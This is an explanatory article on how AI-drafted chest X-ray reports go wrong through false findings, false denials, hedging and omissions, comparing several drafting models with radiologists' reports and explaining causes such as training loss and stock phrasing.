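# Wrong, hedged and missing findings in AI-drafted chest X-ray reports: the risk to patients and the checks proposed

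## What is an AI-drafted chest X-ray report, and in what ways can it be wrong?

An AI-drafted chest X-ray report is text that a computer model generates from a chest X-ray for a radiologist to check, edit and sign. Radiologists, doctors who specialise in interpreting medical images, rarely treat patients, and the written report is their main way of communicating with the clinicians who do. Traditionally, a radiologist dictates the report from scratch or corrects a trainee's draft. With an AI draft, software does the trainee's part. *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, a proof-of-concept study, gives occasional factual errors and omissions as the reason a radiologist must still review automated drafts before clinical use.

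Drafting products are now on the market in South Korea. The regulator there approved Soombit.ai's AIRead-CXR on 1 April 2026 (백, 2026, *숨빗AI, 시리즈A·스케일업 팁스로 150억원 확보…"CT·MRI 판독 AI 확장*) and has since approved Deepnoid's M4CXR (조, 2026, *촤우식 딥노이드 "의료 AI 선도기업 될 것"…M4CXR 상용화가 출발점*). In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration has granted "breakthrough device" status, which speeds up review but does not permit sale, to drafting software from Aidoc (Reuter, 2026, *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*) and Harrison.ai. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), the company's press release, describes its product as investigational.

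### What the image shows and what the report is for

A chest X-ray is a flat image. X-rays pass easily through air and poorly through bone and fluid, so healthy lungs look dark and the ribs, heart and any fluid look pale. The image usually shows a large pneumothorax (air that has leaked into the space between the lung and the chest wall), a large pleural effusion (fluid in the same space), many pneumonias, an enlarged heart and the position of tubes and lines. But everything between the front and back of the chest overlaps in the image, and some diseases barely change how it looks.

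A report can describe a chest X-ray accurately and still be wrong about the patient, because an X-ray can miss disease that a CT scan, which shows the chest in cross-section, reveals. *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) covers 478 patients from a Korean emergency department who had both examinations on the same day. CT showed miliary nodules, tiny spots scattered through the lungs, in 10 of them. Neither the radiologists' X-ray reports nor the drafts from five AI models identified any of these cases. The radiologists' reports identified emphysema, in which the air sacs of the lung break down, in 5 of the 84 patients who had it. Lim and colleagues attribute such misses partly to the limits of the X-ray itself.

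Whoever is looking after the patient requests the X-ray. The Korean study selected patients with fever or chest symptoms. Nearly half had come in because they were short of breath, about a quarter because of fever or chills, and most of the others because of chest pain or a cough. According to *Swin-Qwen3*, a paper on a drafting model, decisions about ventilation, antibiotics and further scans in emergency and intensive care depend on a quick reading. Many X-rays also come from routine health checks of people with no symptoms. About 95 in 100 of these are normal, according to Kim Seong-hyun, the head of a Korean imaging centre, who spoke at Deepnoid's press event.

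A conventional report has two main parts. The "findings" section goes through the image region by region, and each finding is one thing the radiologist saw or looked for, such as an effusion or a misplaced tube. The "impression" is a short conclusion that answers the question that prompted the examination. A clinician in a hurry may read only the impression and miss a correct finding that was left out of it. Software can also write the impression from the findings. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* (Matsuo, Nishio and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which a language model did this. A mistake in the findings can then carry over into the impression.

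Report length varies widely by country and by model. The Korean radiologists' reports had a median length of five words, while those from Google's MedGemma, one of the five models, had a median of 275.

### From the image to the signed report

*Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) describes how reports are drafted at Northwestern Medicine, a Chicago hospital system that put a drafting model into live use in late 2023. Suppose a patient arrives there short of breath, and the emergency doctor suspects a pneumothorax and orders a chest X-ray, giving a reason for it. Once the image is complete, a server collects it from the patient's electronic record, along with an earlier X-ray for comparison, the type of examination, the doctor's reason and the name of the radiologist who will read it. The model then generates a draft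 in about three seconds.

The draft appears as a template in the software radiologists already use to write reports. The radiologist compares the draft with the image and changes, deletes or adds words. For the median chest X-ray, these edits came to about 31 words for every 100 in the draft, though some will have been stylistic. The radiologist then signs the report, and it enters the record, where the emergency doctor reads it and acts on it.

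Clinicians do not always wait for the final report. One Northwestern patient went home from the emergency department after a preliminary reading missed a large pneumothorax. The hospital called the patient back six hours later, after a senior radiologist reread the image. Huang and colleagues were silently testing software that searched AI drafts for urgent cases, and it had detected the pneumothorax. The case is not evidence against AI drafts, but it shows that unsigned text can decide what happens to a patient.

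Hospitals can arrange the steps differently. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* describes a workflow in which junior doctors draft the report, and senior doctors check it and sign it electronically. Patients can then read it in a hospital app or print it at a terminal. The model runs on a separate computer, and the radiologist pastes its text into the reporting software, then edits it.

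AI systems also receive different inputs, which limit what their drafts can properly contain. Harrison.ai's software receives earlier images, the patient's history and earlier reports along with the current X-ray. Lim and colleagues gave their five models only one frontal X-ray each. A model cannot tell from one image that a finding is "unchanged since the previous examination", yet several of the models made such comparisons. The study counted these as hallucinations, which it defined as information that cannot be derived from a single frontal X-ray. An invented pneumothorax does not meet this definition, because a frontal X-ray can show one. Other studies count any invented finding as a hallucination, so their hallucination rates measure something different.

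### How the model produces its text

A vision-language model, which takes an image and produces text about it, writes these drafts. Matsuo and colleagues describe the usual design as an image encoder paired with a language model. The encoder in Huang's system cuts the X-ray into squares 16 pixels wide and turns each one into a list of numbers that represent the patterns in it. A text decoder receives these numbers along with the typed clinical details and generates the report one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

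At every step the decoder calculates a probability for each word in its vocabulary, given the image and the words so far. The software selects a likely word, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until it selects a marker for the end of the report. For example, if the draft so far reads "Lungs are clear. No", the decoder might assign a probability of 0.6 to "pleural", 0.2 to "focal" and 0.1 to "pneumothorax" (invented figures), and the rest to thousands of other words. If the software selects "pleural", then "effusion" will almost certainly come next, and the sentence may end there or continue with "or pneumothorax".

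The model writes a report through a series of word choices and doesn't have to work through a checklist. Those choices determine whether a draft reports a pneumothorax, rules one out or doesn't mention it. Fluent writing is little evidence that a draft is accurate. In the Korean study, raters judged the language of Lingshu, a model from Alibaba, good or excellent 88% of the time, compared with 78% for the radiologists' own reports, but Lingshu's drafts identified none of the nine pneumothoraces.

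### A grid of report states and errors

A report can affirm a finding, deny it, express uncertainty about it or leave it out, and the patient either has the finding or does not. That gives eight combinations, shown here for a right-sided pneumothorax.

| Report state, with sample wording | Patient has a pneumothorax | Patient has no pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|
| **Affirmed:** "Right pneumothorax." | Correct | False affirmation |
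| **Denied:** "No pneumothorax." | False denial | Correct |
| **Uncertain:** "Possible small right pneumothorax." | Fair if the air is hard to make out; hedging error if it is obvious | Fair if a fold of skin imitates the edge of the lung; hedging error if the image is plainly normal |
| **Not mentioned:** "Heart size normal." | Omission | No error, though the reader cannot tell whether anyone looked |

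Two patients in the Korean study are examples of the outer rows. A 35-year-old man with chest discomfort had fluid around his heart and left lung. The draft from MedVersa, a model from Harvard, added a pneumothorax that he did not have, which is a false affirmation. A 26-year-old man with chest pain had a large right pneumothorax, which Lingshu's draft left out.

Hedging errors fit the grid less neatly, because they depend on what the image supports as well as what the patient has. "Possible pneumothorax" may be exactly right for a blurred image of a healthy chest. Overconfidence falls in the top two rows. A flat "No pneumothorax" on an image that leaves room for doubt is a hedging error, and it is also a false denial if the patient has one. Huang and colleagues found something similar. Among 33 X-rays with an unexpected pneumothorax serious enough for a call to the clinical team, their software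 failed to flag nine. In eight of those nine, the radiologist had qualified the finding as "small", "suspected" or "uncertain", whereas the model's draft ruled out any significant pneumothorax. However, ruling out a significant pneumothorax does not strictly rule out a small one.

The grid classifies one finding at a time, but a report includes many. AIRead-CXR handles at least 57, so a single draft can be right about a pneumothorax and omit a nodule. A draft that reads only "normal" denies every finding at once. Kim sees the main benefit of M4CXR in such drafts, because a radiologist who could rely on the software to filter out the 95 normal images in 100 health checks would have only five to read. Any disease in those 95 would then be reported as absent.

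Some mistakes occupy two cells of the grid. If the air is on the right and the draft places it on the left, the left side has a false affirmation and the right side has an omission or a false denial. Other mistakes fall outside the grid because they are not about a finding. For the 26-year-old with the large pneumothorax, MedVersa's draft included an invented statement about communication with a physician. A reader who believed that someone had already passed on the finding might not call.

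### Why silence reads as denial

A five-word report cannot mention every finding that a radiologist might look for. Lim and colleagues checked for fifteen findings, and most of the reports in their study must have left out most of them. By convention, clinicians take an unmentioned finding to be absent, so if the report reads "Right pleural effusion", they assume that there is no pneumothorax. Omitting a finding that is present therefore misleads them in much the same way as wrongly denying it. When a finding is omitted, however, the radiologist editing the draft has no false sentence to correct.

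Researchers often adopt the same convention when they score reports with a labeler, software that records the state of each finding in a report. The labeler in the Korean study marked every finding as present or absent, so a finding that the report never mentioned counted as absent. The labeler for CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays from Stanford, has a separate label for "uncertain", as Matsuo and colleagues explain. With only two labels, "possible pneumothorax" has to be recorded as present or absent, so the results don't show hedging errors.

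### Measuring the errors

Researchers can judge a report wrong only by comparing it with a reference standard, which they treat as the truth. The standard may be a CT scan from the same day, the judgment of a panel of radiologists, or the final report signed by a radiologist. Sensitivity is the share of reports that state a finding among patients who have it according to the standard. Specificity is the share of reports that do not state the finding among patients who do not have it.

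The radiologists' own reports in the Korean study make a convenient example. CT, the reference standard, showed a pneumothorax in 9 of the 478 patients, and the X-ray reports stated it in 7 of them:

sensitivity = 7 ÷ 9 = 78%

Of the other 469 patients, 468 had reports without a pneumothorax and one had a false affirmation:

specificity = 468 ÷ 469 = 99.8%

The 78% sensitivity is based on only nine patients, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 40% to 97%. The 78% figure also doesn't show whether the two missed cases were false denials or omissions, because both lower sensitivity in the same way.

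When a finding is rare, a large share of the software's alarms can be false even if its specificity is high. The software that Huang and colleagues tested for urgent pneumothorax had a specificity of 99.9%. It flagged 78 of 97,651 X-rays, and 22 of those flags (28%) were false. The share was this high because so few of the patients had the condition.

Whether a report counts as wrong can depend on the reference standard. If the standard is CT, a report that leaves out miliary nodules is wrong even if nobody could have seen them on the X-ray. A panel looking only at the X-ray would accept that report. If the standard is the radiologist's signed report, as it was for the Northwestern software, a pneumothorax that both the model and the radiologist missed does not count as a miss.

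## How often are AI drafts wrong, compared with radiologists' reports?

The answer depends on the model and on whose reports researchers compare it with. In the Korean study of five models, one made fewer serious errors than the hospital's radiologists and the other four made more. In another Korean study, which tested software from the company behind the best of those models, the radiologists' reports did better once raters required text they could sign unchanged.

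### How raters grade a report

Many of these studies ask radiologists to grade reports on RADPEER, a scale that the American College of Radiology (ACR) created so that colleagues could check one another's work. According to ACR's *RADPEER Instructions and FAQ*, a radiologist who opens a new examination during ordinary reading scores the report on the patient's previous one. A score of 1 means agreement. A 2 is an understandable miss, which the reviewer would not ordinarily expect a colleague to avoid, and a 3 is a mistake that a colleague should avoid most of the time. The reviewer can add "a" if the discrepancy is unlikely to matter clinically and "b" if it is likely to. Leaving out a large pneumothorax would be scored 3b, and leaving out a sliver of air hidden behind a rib might be scored 2a. ACR has set no benchmark for an acceptable number of bad scores.

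RADPEER gives the whole report one score for how serious the disagreement is. A false affirmation, a false denial and an omission can all be scored 3b, so a 3b rate doesn't show which kind of error a model tends to make.

The four-point acceptability scale measures how much work a radiologist would have to do before using the report. Lim and colleagues give the lowest grade to reports with major factual errors, such as missing a finding that needs action or naming the wrong side of the body, that make them unsafe to use even after editing. Reports with the second grade need major revision, those with the third need quick edits that leave the core content alone, and those with the top grade are ready to sign. The top two grades count as acceptable under the "standard" criterion, but only the top grade does under the "stringent" one, which a report can fail for slightly awkward phrasing. The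 scale resembles one in *CXR-LLaVA*, a paper on an earlier drafting model, except that 1 is the best grade there.

### Six reports on each of 478 patients

The most detailed comparison is the emergency-department study by Lim and colleagues, from Seoul National University Hospital. Its 478 patients were sicker than most people who have a chest X-ray, and only 78 of them had a normal CT.

Each of the 478 patients had six reports, one written by the hospital's radiologist at the time and one from each of five models (AIRead, Lingshu, MAIRA-2, MedGemma and MedVersa). Three thoracic radiologists graded all six against the X-ray, not the CT, in random order and without knowing who or what had written them. The percentages below are shares of the resulting 1,434 gradings for each source.

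| Share of gradings (%) | Radiologists | AIRead | MedGemma | MAIRA-2 | MedVersa | Lingshu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADPEER 3b | 13.9 | 5.3 | 16.8 | 24.5 | 25.9 | 43.0 |
| RADPEER 2b or 3b | 30.3 | 20.3 | 27.9 | 36.8 | 38.4 | 57.1 |
| Acceptable, standard criterion | 74.3 | 84.5 | 71.4 | 65.6 | 63.7 | 41.1 |
| Acceptable, stringent criterion | 43.5 | 58.2 | 42.9 | 37.3 | 39.7 | 25.3 |
| Hallucination | 0.1 | 0.3 | 5.4 | 17.4 | 12.3 | 11.0 |
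| Language good or excellent | 78.1 | 82.9 | 69.7 | 78.4 | 88.4 | 88.0 |

AIRead's drafts received a 3b rating less than half as often as the radiologists' reports. MedGemma's 3b rate was slightly higher than the radiologists', but the differences in clinically significant misses of either kind (2b or 3b) and on the stringent criterion were small enough to be due to chance. The other three models were clearly worse than the radiologists, and more than half of Lingshu's drafts were unacceptable or needed major revision.

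The radiologists' 13.9% is far above the rates peer review usually finds. *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* cites published rates of 2.9% to 4.4% for any discrepancy, on an older four-point version of RADPEER. Yi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, put the error rate of radiology reports in general at 3% to 5%. The patients in the Seoul study were ill enough to need a CT, and three specialists were looking for mistakes, whereas a colleague doing routine peer review checks reports while reading something else. The 13.9% is useful for comparing the six sources on these patients, but it is not a general error rate for radiologists reading chest X-rays.

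The hallucination row leaves out invented findings that an X-ray can show, because the study defined hallucination narrowly. For example, Lingshu's draft reported a breathing tube in a 66-year-old woman with a fever whose X-ray all the readers took to be normal. The study counted this as a false positive, not a hallucination. AIRead's 0.3% therefore means that it almost never referred to things it had not been given, but does not show how often it invented disease. MAIRA-2's 17.4% may partly reflect the test, because Microsoft built the model to use earlier X-rays, side views and the reason for the examination, and the study left those fields blank.

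MedVersa, like Lingshu, combined fluent wording with poor accuracy. They had the best language scores of all six sources and the two highest 3b rates. MedGemma had the worst language score and the lowest 3b rate of the four open models, partly because its long drafts list many possible diagnoses. However, the raters agreed little on language. All three gave the same verdict on only 15% of MedGemma's drafts, and one consistently marked down its lists of diagnoses.

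### Individual findings, checked against CT

In the other half of the study, thoracic radiologists read the CT scans and recorded which of fifteen findings each patient had. A labeler then extracted the same findings from the reports. The table gives sensitivity and then specificity for four of the findings.

| Sensitivity / specificity (%) | Pneumothorax (9 patients) | Pleural effusion (202) | Lung opacity (257) | Nodule or mass (112) |
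|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 77.8 / 99.8 | 43.1 / 97.5 | 60.7 / 85.1 | 20.5 / 97.0 |
| AIRead | 77.8 / 100 | 68.3 / 92.0 | 77.8 / 70.6 | 36.6 / 87.4 |
| MedGemma | 22.2 / 98.1 | 71.8 / 75.0 | 76.7 / 47.5 | 26.8 / 82.8 |
| MAIRA-2 | 55.6 / 99.6 | 43.6 / 91.3 | 51.4 / 82.8 | 7.1 / 98.1 |
| MedVersa | 44.4 / 99.4 | 48.0 / 97.1 | 39.3 / 86.9 | 3.6 / 98.4 |
| Lingshu | 0 / 99.6 | 21.3 / 90.2 | 16.3 / 89.1 | 0.9 / 99.5 |

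"Lung opacity" here means a hazy or solid white area in the lung, as pneumonia often causes. The first column is based on only nine pneumothoraces, which is enough to distinguish Lingshu from the radiologists but too few for most other comparisons.

In the other three columns, AIRead found more disease than the radiologists but also reported more that wasn't there. Compared with the radiologists' reports, AIRead's drafts correctly reported pleural effusion in 51 more patients and wrongly reported it in 15 more. For lung opacity, they were correct in 44 more patients and wrong in 32 more. For nodules, the extra false reports outnumbered the extra correct ones, 35 to 18. CT confirmed a nodule or mass in about two-thirds of the cases where a radiologist's report mentioned one, and in a little under half of those where AIRead's draft did.

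MedGemma matched AIRead's sensitivity for lung opacity, but it also reported an opacity in 116 of the 221 patients who had none. A radiologist would have to delete the false finding from each of those 116 drafts.

CT is a hard standard for an X-ray report. The radiologists called 156 of the X-rays normal, but only 78 patients had a normal CT, so at least half of those X-rays came from patients with an abnormal CT. Of the 59 patients with a pericardial effusion (fluid around the heart), MedGemma reported it in three, and neither the radiologists nor the other AI models reported it in any. But the difficulty of reading X-rays can't account for all the radiologists' misses, because AIRead detected many of the other effusions they missed on the same images.

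Radiologists may have deliberately left out some of the findings they appear to have missed. Their reports stated an enlarged heart in 16 of the 75 patients whose CT showed one, and AIRead's drafts stated it in 65. An enlarged heart is among the easier things to see on a chest X-ray, and a radiologist reading for pneumonia may well see it and leave it out of a five-word report. The labeler counts that as a miss, so the sensitivity figures measure what radiologists write down rather than what they see.

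### How far to trust AIRead's lead

The radiologists in the comparison worked under unusual conditions. Residents, who are radiologists in training, did most of the reading until February 2024, when a strike by junior doctors and medical students left board-certified radiologists to do the emergency work on top of their usual duties. Lim and colleagues warn that this may have made the radiologists look worse than they are.

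The strike can't explain the whole gap. Residents wrote about three quarters of the reports, mostly before it began, and raters gave those a 3b 13.3% of the time, against 5.6% for AIRead on the same patients. For the board-certified radiologists, who were working during the strike, the figures were 15.8% and 4.4%. How AIRead would compare with a specialist with a normal workload is still unknown. Some of the radiologists may also have finished the X-ray report after seeing the CT, which would bias the comparison in their favour.

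The raters disagreed about which reports deserved a 3b score. Lim and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. For 3b scores, kappa was 0.389 across all the reports and only 0.069 for AIRead's. All three raters gave the same verdict on 86% of AIRead's drafts, but 3b scores were so rare that raters assigning them at random, at the same rate, would have agreed on about 85%.

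Those figures allow a stricter count, in which a draft is seriously wrong if any one of the three specialists thinks so. The raters split on the other 14% of AIRead's drafts, about 67 of them, with at least one scoring an unacceptable and significant miss and at least one not. AIRead received only 76 such scores in all, so no more than three drafts can have received one from all three raters. On the stricter count, AIRead's rate is about 14% instead of 5.3%, and the radiologists' reports were wrong at least 28% of the time. AIRead still has the lower error rate, but the size of the rate depends heavily on how many raters are asked.

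Weak agreement between reviewers is an old problem with RADPEER. In *Interrater agreement in the evaluation of discrepant imaging findings* (2012), 21 specialists scored 25 cases from a hospital's quality assurance files. Their kappa was 0.11, and in 20 of the 25 cases they disagreed about whether there was a discrepancy.

Several features of the study may have favoured AIRead. One of the five authors works for its maker, Soombit.ai, and the three raters were also authors, although Lim and colleagues declared no funding. AIRead was trained on about 14 million X-rays with reports, many from 11 large Korean hospitals. The paper does not name these hospitals, so the test hospital may have been one of them. AIRead also writes in the short Korean style the raters were used to, with a median of ten words. The labeler follows the design of an earlier tool, CheX-GPT. Four of CheX-GPT's six developers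 were also among Hong, Ham and colleagues (2025), who evaluated an early version of AIRead in *Diagnostic Accuracy and Clinical Value of a Domain-specific Multimodal Generative AI Model*. If the labeler reads short Korean-style reports more accurately than a 275-word draft, the table of findings makes AIRead look slightly better than it is.

The other models were also at a disadvantage. The researchers used the smaller versions of MedGemma and Lingshu, and prompted MedGemma only with "Describe this X-ray". They gave none of the models extra training, and all of the models date from 2025 or earlier. The study tested a research version of AIRead (0.2.5) that had no regulatory approval, so its results may not apply to the product that Korea approved in April 2026. The study took place in one hospital, and the researchers didn't check whether better reports led to better care.

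### A study in which the radiologists did better

Eui Jin Hwang and colleagues, also at Seoul National University Hospital, published a similar comparison in *Radiology* in September 2025. They tested KARA-CXR, another Soombit.ai model, trained on 8.8 million X-ray reports. Seven thoracic radiologists used the acceptability scale to grade its drafts and radiologists' reports from three clinical settings. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable*, 88.4% of the AI reports and 89.2% of the radiologists' reports were acceptable under the standard criterion. Under the stringent criterion, the figures were 66.8% and 75.7%. The drafts were usually good enough to edit, but the radiologists' reports were more often ready to sign. Most of the seven didn't think the AI reports were reliable enough to replace radiologists' reports.

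The AI reports again caught more abnormalities than the radiologists' reports but also raised more false alarms. For abnormalities that needed action, their sensitivity was 81.2% against the radiologists' 59.4%, and their specificity was 81.0% against 93.6%. Whether that is a good trade depends on how common such abnormalities are. If 200 of 1,000 patients had something that needed action, as might happen in an emergency department, the AI reports would at these rates identify 44 more of the 200 than the radiologists' reports would, and raise about 100 more false alarms. If only 50 of the 1,000 did, as in a health check, the AI reports would identify 11 more of them and raise about 120 more false alarms. The rates would not carry over exactly in practice, since the mix of disease changes too, but the radiologist would still have to strike out more false alarms for each extra case when the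 disease is rarer.

The two Seoul studies seem to contradict each other on the stringent criterion. The AI scores are fairly close, at 66.8% for KARA-CXR and 58.2% for AIRead, but the radiologists' scores are much further apart, at 75.7% in Hwang's study and 43.5% in the later one. Differences in patients and raters, the residents and the strike could explain some of this gap. Whatever the cause, the claim that AI drafts now beat radiologists' reports rests at least as much on a weak set of human reports as on an unusually strong model.

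AI and radiologist reports scored similarly in a large chest X-ray study described in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* (Huang, Zhu and Ni, 2026). Raters accepted 70.5% of the AI reports and 73.3% of the radiologists'. Reports missed findings at rates of 18.5% for the AI and 17.8% for the radiologists. The review covered 101 studies of AI-written medical reports, 36 of them on chest X-rays. It judged none to be at low risk of bias and 86 to be at high or serious risk. It did not combine the studies into a single error rate because their tasks and definitions of error differed so much.

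Who grades the reports may also matter. In Huang, Neill and colleagues (2023), *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Chest Radiograph Interpretation in the Emergency Department*, emergency physicians rated AI drafts for 500 emergency X-rays about as accurate as the in-house radiologists' reports. They act on these reports, so they are well placed to judge whether one is usable, but less well placed than a thoracic radiologist to notice a faint nodule that it leaves out.

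### Percentages that do not count reports

Yi and colleagues summarise a systematic review by Yaara Artsi and others with the line "Hallucinations 44%, misdiagnoses 55%, missing details 66%". These percentages are the shares of the review's nine studies that had each problem, not error rates for reports. Four, five and six ninths are 44.4%, 55.6% and 66.7%, which match the quoted figures once the decimals are cut off. The same line also gives "0% external validation", which makes sense only as a share of studies. A study with one hallucination in a thousand reports would count as much as a study with five hundred, so the 44% does not mean that nearly half of AI-written reports contain a hallucination.

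They aren't specific to chest X-rays either. *Large language models in radiology reporting* (Artsi, Klang and colleagues, 2025), the later version of the review, expanded the set to fifteen studies. Only four of these tested models that write a full report from an image, while the other eleven tested models that turn written findings into an impression.

Studies of newer drafting models often have radiologists grade the drafts but include no human reports for comparison. For *CPVB-RG* (2026), three radiologists assessed drafts for 135 X-rays. They judged 60.7% completely correct and another 28.9% correct apart from minor omissions. The remaining one in ten mixed right and wrong statements, left out something important or did worse. The researchers chose the X-rays to cover a wide range of findings, so the figures would probably be different for ordinary patients. Without radiologists' reports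 on the same 135 X-rays, nobody can tell whether radiologists would have done better. *TransXplainRRG* (2026) also lacks human reports for comparison. Two radiologists graded the risk that its drafts posed and agreed only moderately. When a patient had several tubes and lines, the draft often reported some and left out the rest, an error that checking drafts against a list of diseases would miss.

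## Why does a draft state a finding that is absent, or deny one that is present?

A draft may read "No pneumothorax" for a patient who has one because the image encoder missed the thin line that marks the edge of the collapsed lung. The encoder may also have detected the line, but the decoder wrote the usual sentence anyway. Models that learned by matching X-rays with reports also often treat "pneumothorax" and "no pneumothorax" as nearly the same thing. Each of these causes can also lead a draft to report a pneumothorax in a patient who has none. The sentence looks the same whatever the cause, so researchers have to alter the images or examine the numbers inside the model to tell the causes apart.

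### What the encoder misses and what the decoder leaves unwritten

Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, put yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays to eight open systems. One was a simple classifier that used the output of an image encoder, RAD-DINO. It had no language model, so learned habits of wording could not cause its errors. Its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity, where guessing scores 50%) was 68.5% on whether a finding was present, and none of the other systems that used the image beat it. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86.0% and 82.0%, while the systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%. Much of the error therefore seems to arise before a decoder writes any text, though a better classifier might have extracted more from the same encoder.

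Other models register a finding and still deny it. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models*, asked five open models whether an X-ray showed a pneumothorax (collapsed lung), using 432 X-rays labelled as showing one and 432 labelled as not. HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL answered "no" all 864 times, often with a fluent explanation that described the signs of one and then ruled them out. Neither rewording the question nor using larger images helped much. In a second collection, where radiologists had outlined every pneumothorax, both models missed all 432, including the 144 largest. A version of Qwen2.5-VL ten times the size found 4.4% of the pneumothoraces in the first collection.

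Kale and Bajwa then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the values the two models compute internally. The probe could detect pneumothorax even though the models' answers always denied it. They attribute the failure partly to a weak internal representation of pneumothorax and partly to suppression at the output.

A model can be better at answering yes-or-no questions about an image than at drafting a report on it. Lingshu's drafts identified none of the nine pneumothoraces in the study by Lim and colleagues, but when Kale and Bajwa asked it directly whether a pneumothorax was present, it detected 67% of the 432 in their first collection. Although the images were different, Lingshu can apparently recognise many pneumothoraces that it would not mention unprompted.

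*SelfCue* (2026) measured how much information each stage of drafting a chest CT report loses. It used AUROC, a scale on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of patients with and without an abnormality. A probe on the encoder's output scored 0.848. The language model's internal layers kept nearly all of that information, but the finished reports scored only 0.739. If the scan itself counts as 1, the encoder lost 0.152 and the writing lost another 0.109. Part of the second loss may come from the scoring, since a report states that a finding is present or absent while a probe can give a graded score.

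*Closing the Perception-Report Gap in Chest CT Reporting through Autoregressive Finding Decisions* (2026) gives an example in which a probe recovered lung nodules, calcified arteries and medical material from one patient's scan, yet the model's report called the examination normal. A version of the model that decided on each finding before writing about it reported all of them.

### What the training loss rewards

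A drafting model learns by predicting real reports one word at a time. At each position, the training software supplies the X-ray and the report's true words so far, and checks what probability the model gave to the true next word. The loss for the whole report is the sum of these penalties:

loss = − Σ log p(next word | image, earlier words)

The penalty for a word, called the loss, is zero if the model gave that word a probability of 1 and large if it gave the word a low probability. Training adjusts the model to lower the total loss. *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* (2026) describes a system that still trains its report generator this way, alongside a separate loss for diagnosis.

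Suppose the radiologist's report reads "No pneumothorax. Small left effusion." Two models give its words these invented probabilities:

| True word | Model A: probability | Model A: penalty | Model B: probability | Model B: penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| pneumothorax | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Small | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.3 |
| left | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| effusion | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
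| **Total** | | **2.8** | | **2.8** |

Model A predicted "Right" as the report's first word when the true word was "No", so on its own it would have written "Right pneumothorax", a false affirmation. Model B predicted "Tiny" instead of "Small", which would change almost nothing for the patient. Their losses are identical. During training, the software also supplies the true word before the model predicts the next one. After model A misses "No", it continues from the true "No", so it is never penalized for the rest of the false sentence.

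Real models have limited capacity, and learning a radiologist's favourite phrases can lower the training loss as much as learning which patients have a pneumothorax. The loss does not favour mistakes with "no", though, because a model that predicted perfectly would get every "no" right and have the lowest possible loss.

The words that convey the diagnosis are a small part of a report. *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) scored the words in 10,000 generated reports by importance. Hiding the top 10% changed the diagnoses the reports expressed 32.7% of the time, against 16.4% for a random 10%.

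One remedy, used in *LLM-RG4* (2024), is to give more weight in the training loss to the diagnostic words in sentences that affirm a finding or express uncertainty about it. A labeler identifies these sentences. The added weight increases the penalty for denying a finding that the radiologist reported. The "No" in a true "No pneumothorax" gets no extra weight, so the remedy does less to prevent false affirmations.

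### Stock sentences and common findings

Radiologists reuse the same phrases for normal X-rays. Ko and Park (2025), in *Bringing CLIP to the Clinic*, counted the most frequent reports in the training data of MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection of chest X-rays and reports. "No acute cardiopulmonary process" appeared 15,829 times. The five most frequent wordings, which all denied findings, made up about 27,000 reports. MIMIC-CXR is weighted towards intensive care, and Ko and Park estimate that normal cases and templated wording account for over three-quarters of reports in general hospitals.

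Some invented figures show how this leads to false denials. Suppose that 97 of every 100 training reports that mention pneumothorax deny it. The encoder finds a pattern that is ten times as common in patients with a pneumothorax as in patients without one. The odds of a pneumothorax are then 30 to 97, a probability of about 24%. A decoder that has learned these odds exactly, and always selects the most likely wording, writes "No pneumothorax" and is wrong for about one in four such patients. The image evidence favours a pneumothorax in these patients but is too weak to outweigh the high share of denials in the training reports.

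*Discrete Diffusion Language Models for Interactive Radiology Report Drafting* (2026) gives an example of a stock sentence replacing a true one. Researchers removed the sentence "There is minimal pulmonary vascular congestion" from a report and had models fill the gap. A model that writes word by word supplied "Lungs are clear without focal consolidation." A diffusion model, which can fill in words in any order and so use the text on both sides of the gap, restored the finding of congestion.

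Removing the image shows what a model writes by default. *Learning Entity-Informed Token Weights for Local Vision-Language Pretraining in Chest X-rays* (2026) tested models with a blank image. MAIRA-2, MedGemma and CheXagent wrote reports with no abnormal findings, while MedVersa and several others invented abnormalities. The paper calls a normal report reasonable, since a blank image shows nothing abnormal. In a real department, though, the same report would deny disease in a patient whose image had failed to load. Lotfinia and colleagues saw similar behaviour when they replaced each X-ray with random noise or a photograph of a cat. The multimodal systems that normally used the image either declined to answer or answered "No" every time.

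A model's habit of writing what is common in its training data can also lead it to report findings that are absent, particularly common ones. Wang and Li (2026), in *HalluCXR*, compared six models' output on 856 X-rays with the findings in the radiologists' reports. The models most often falsely reported lung opacity (29.6%), pleural effusion (28.2%) and an enlarged heart (24.1%). They tended to miss rare findings, including 71.2% of pneumothoraces and 75.0% of fractures. These rates probably do not apply to drafting products, because most of the six models were general-purpose and one of the three prompts invited speculation by asking for possible diagnoses. The rates for rare findings are also based on few images, as only 21 showed a pneumothorax. But the overall pattern is what one would expect from the training data.

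A model may also infer a finding from other parts of the image. In the blank-image study, MAIRA-2 still reported a pneumothorax after researchers erased only the part of the X-ray that showed it. It may have relied on other clues, possibly a chest drain, since many patients treated for a pneumothorax have one. A model that has learned this association could report a pneumothorax that has already resolved.

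### The word "no" in models that match images with text

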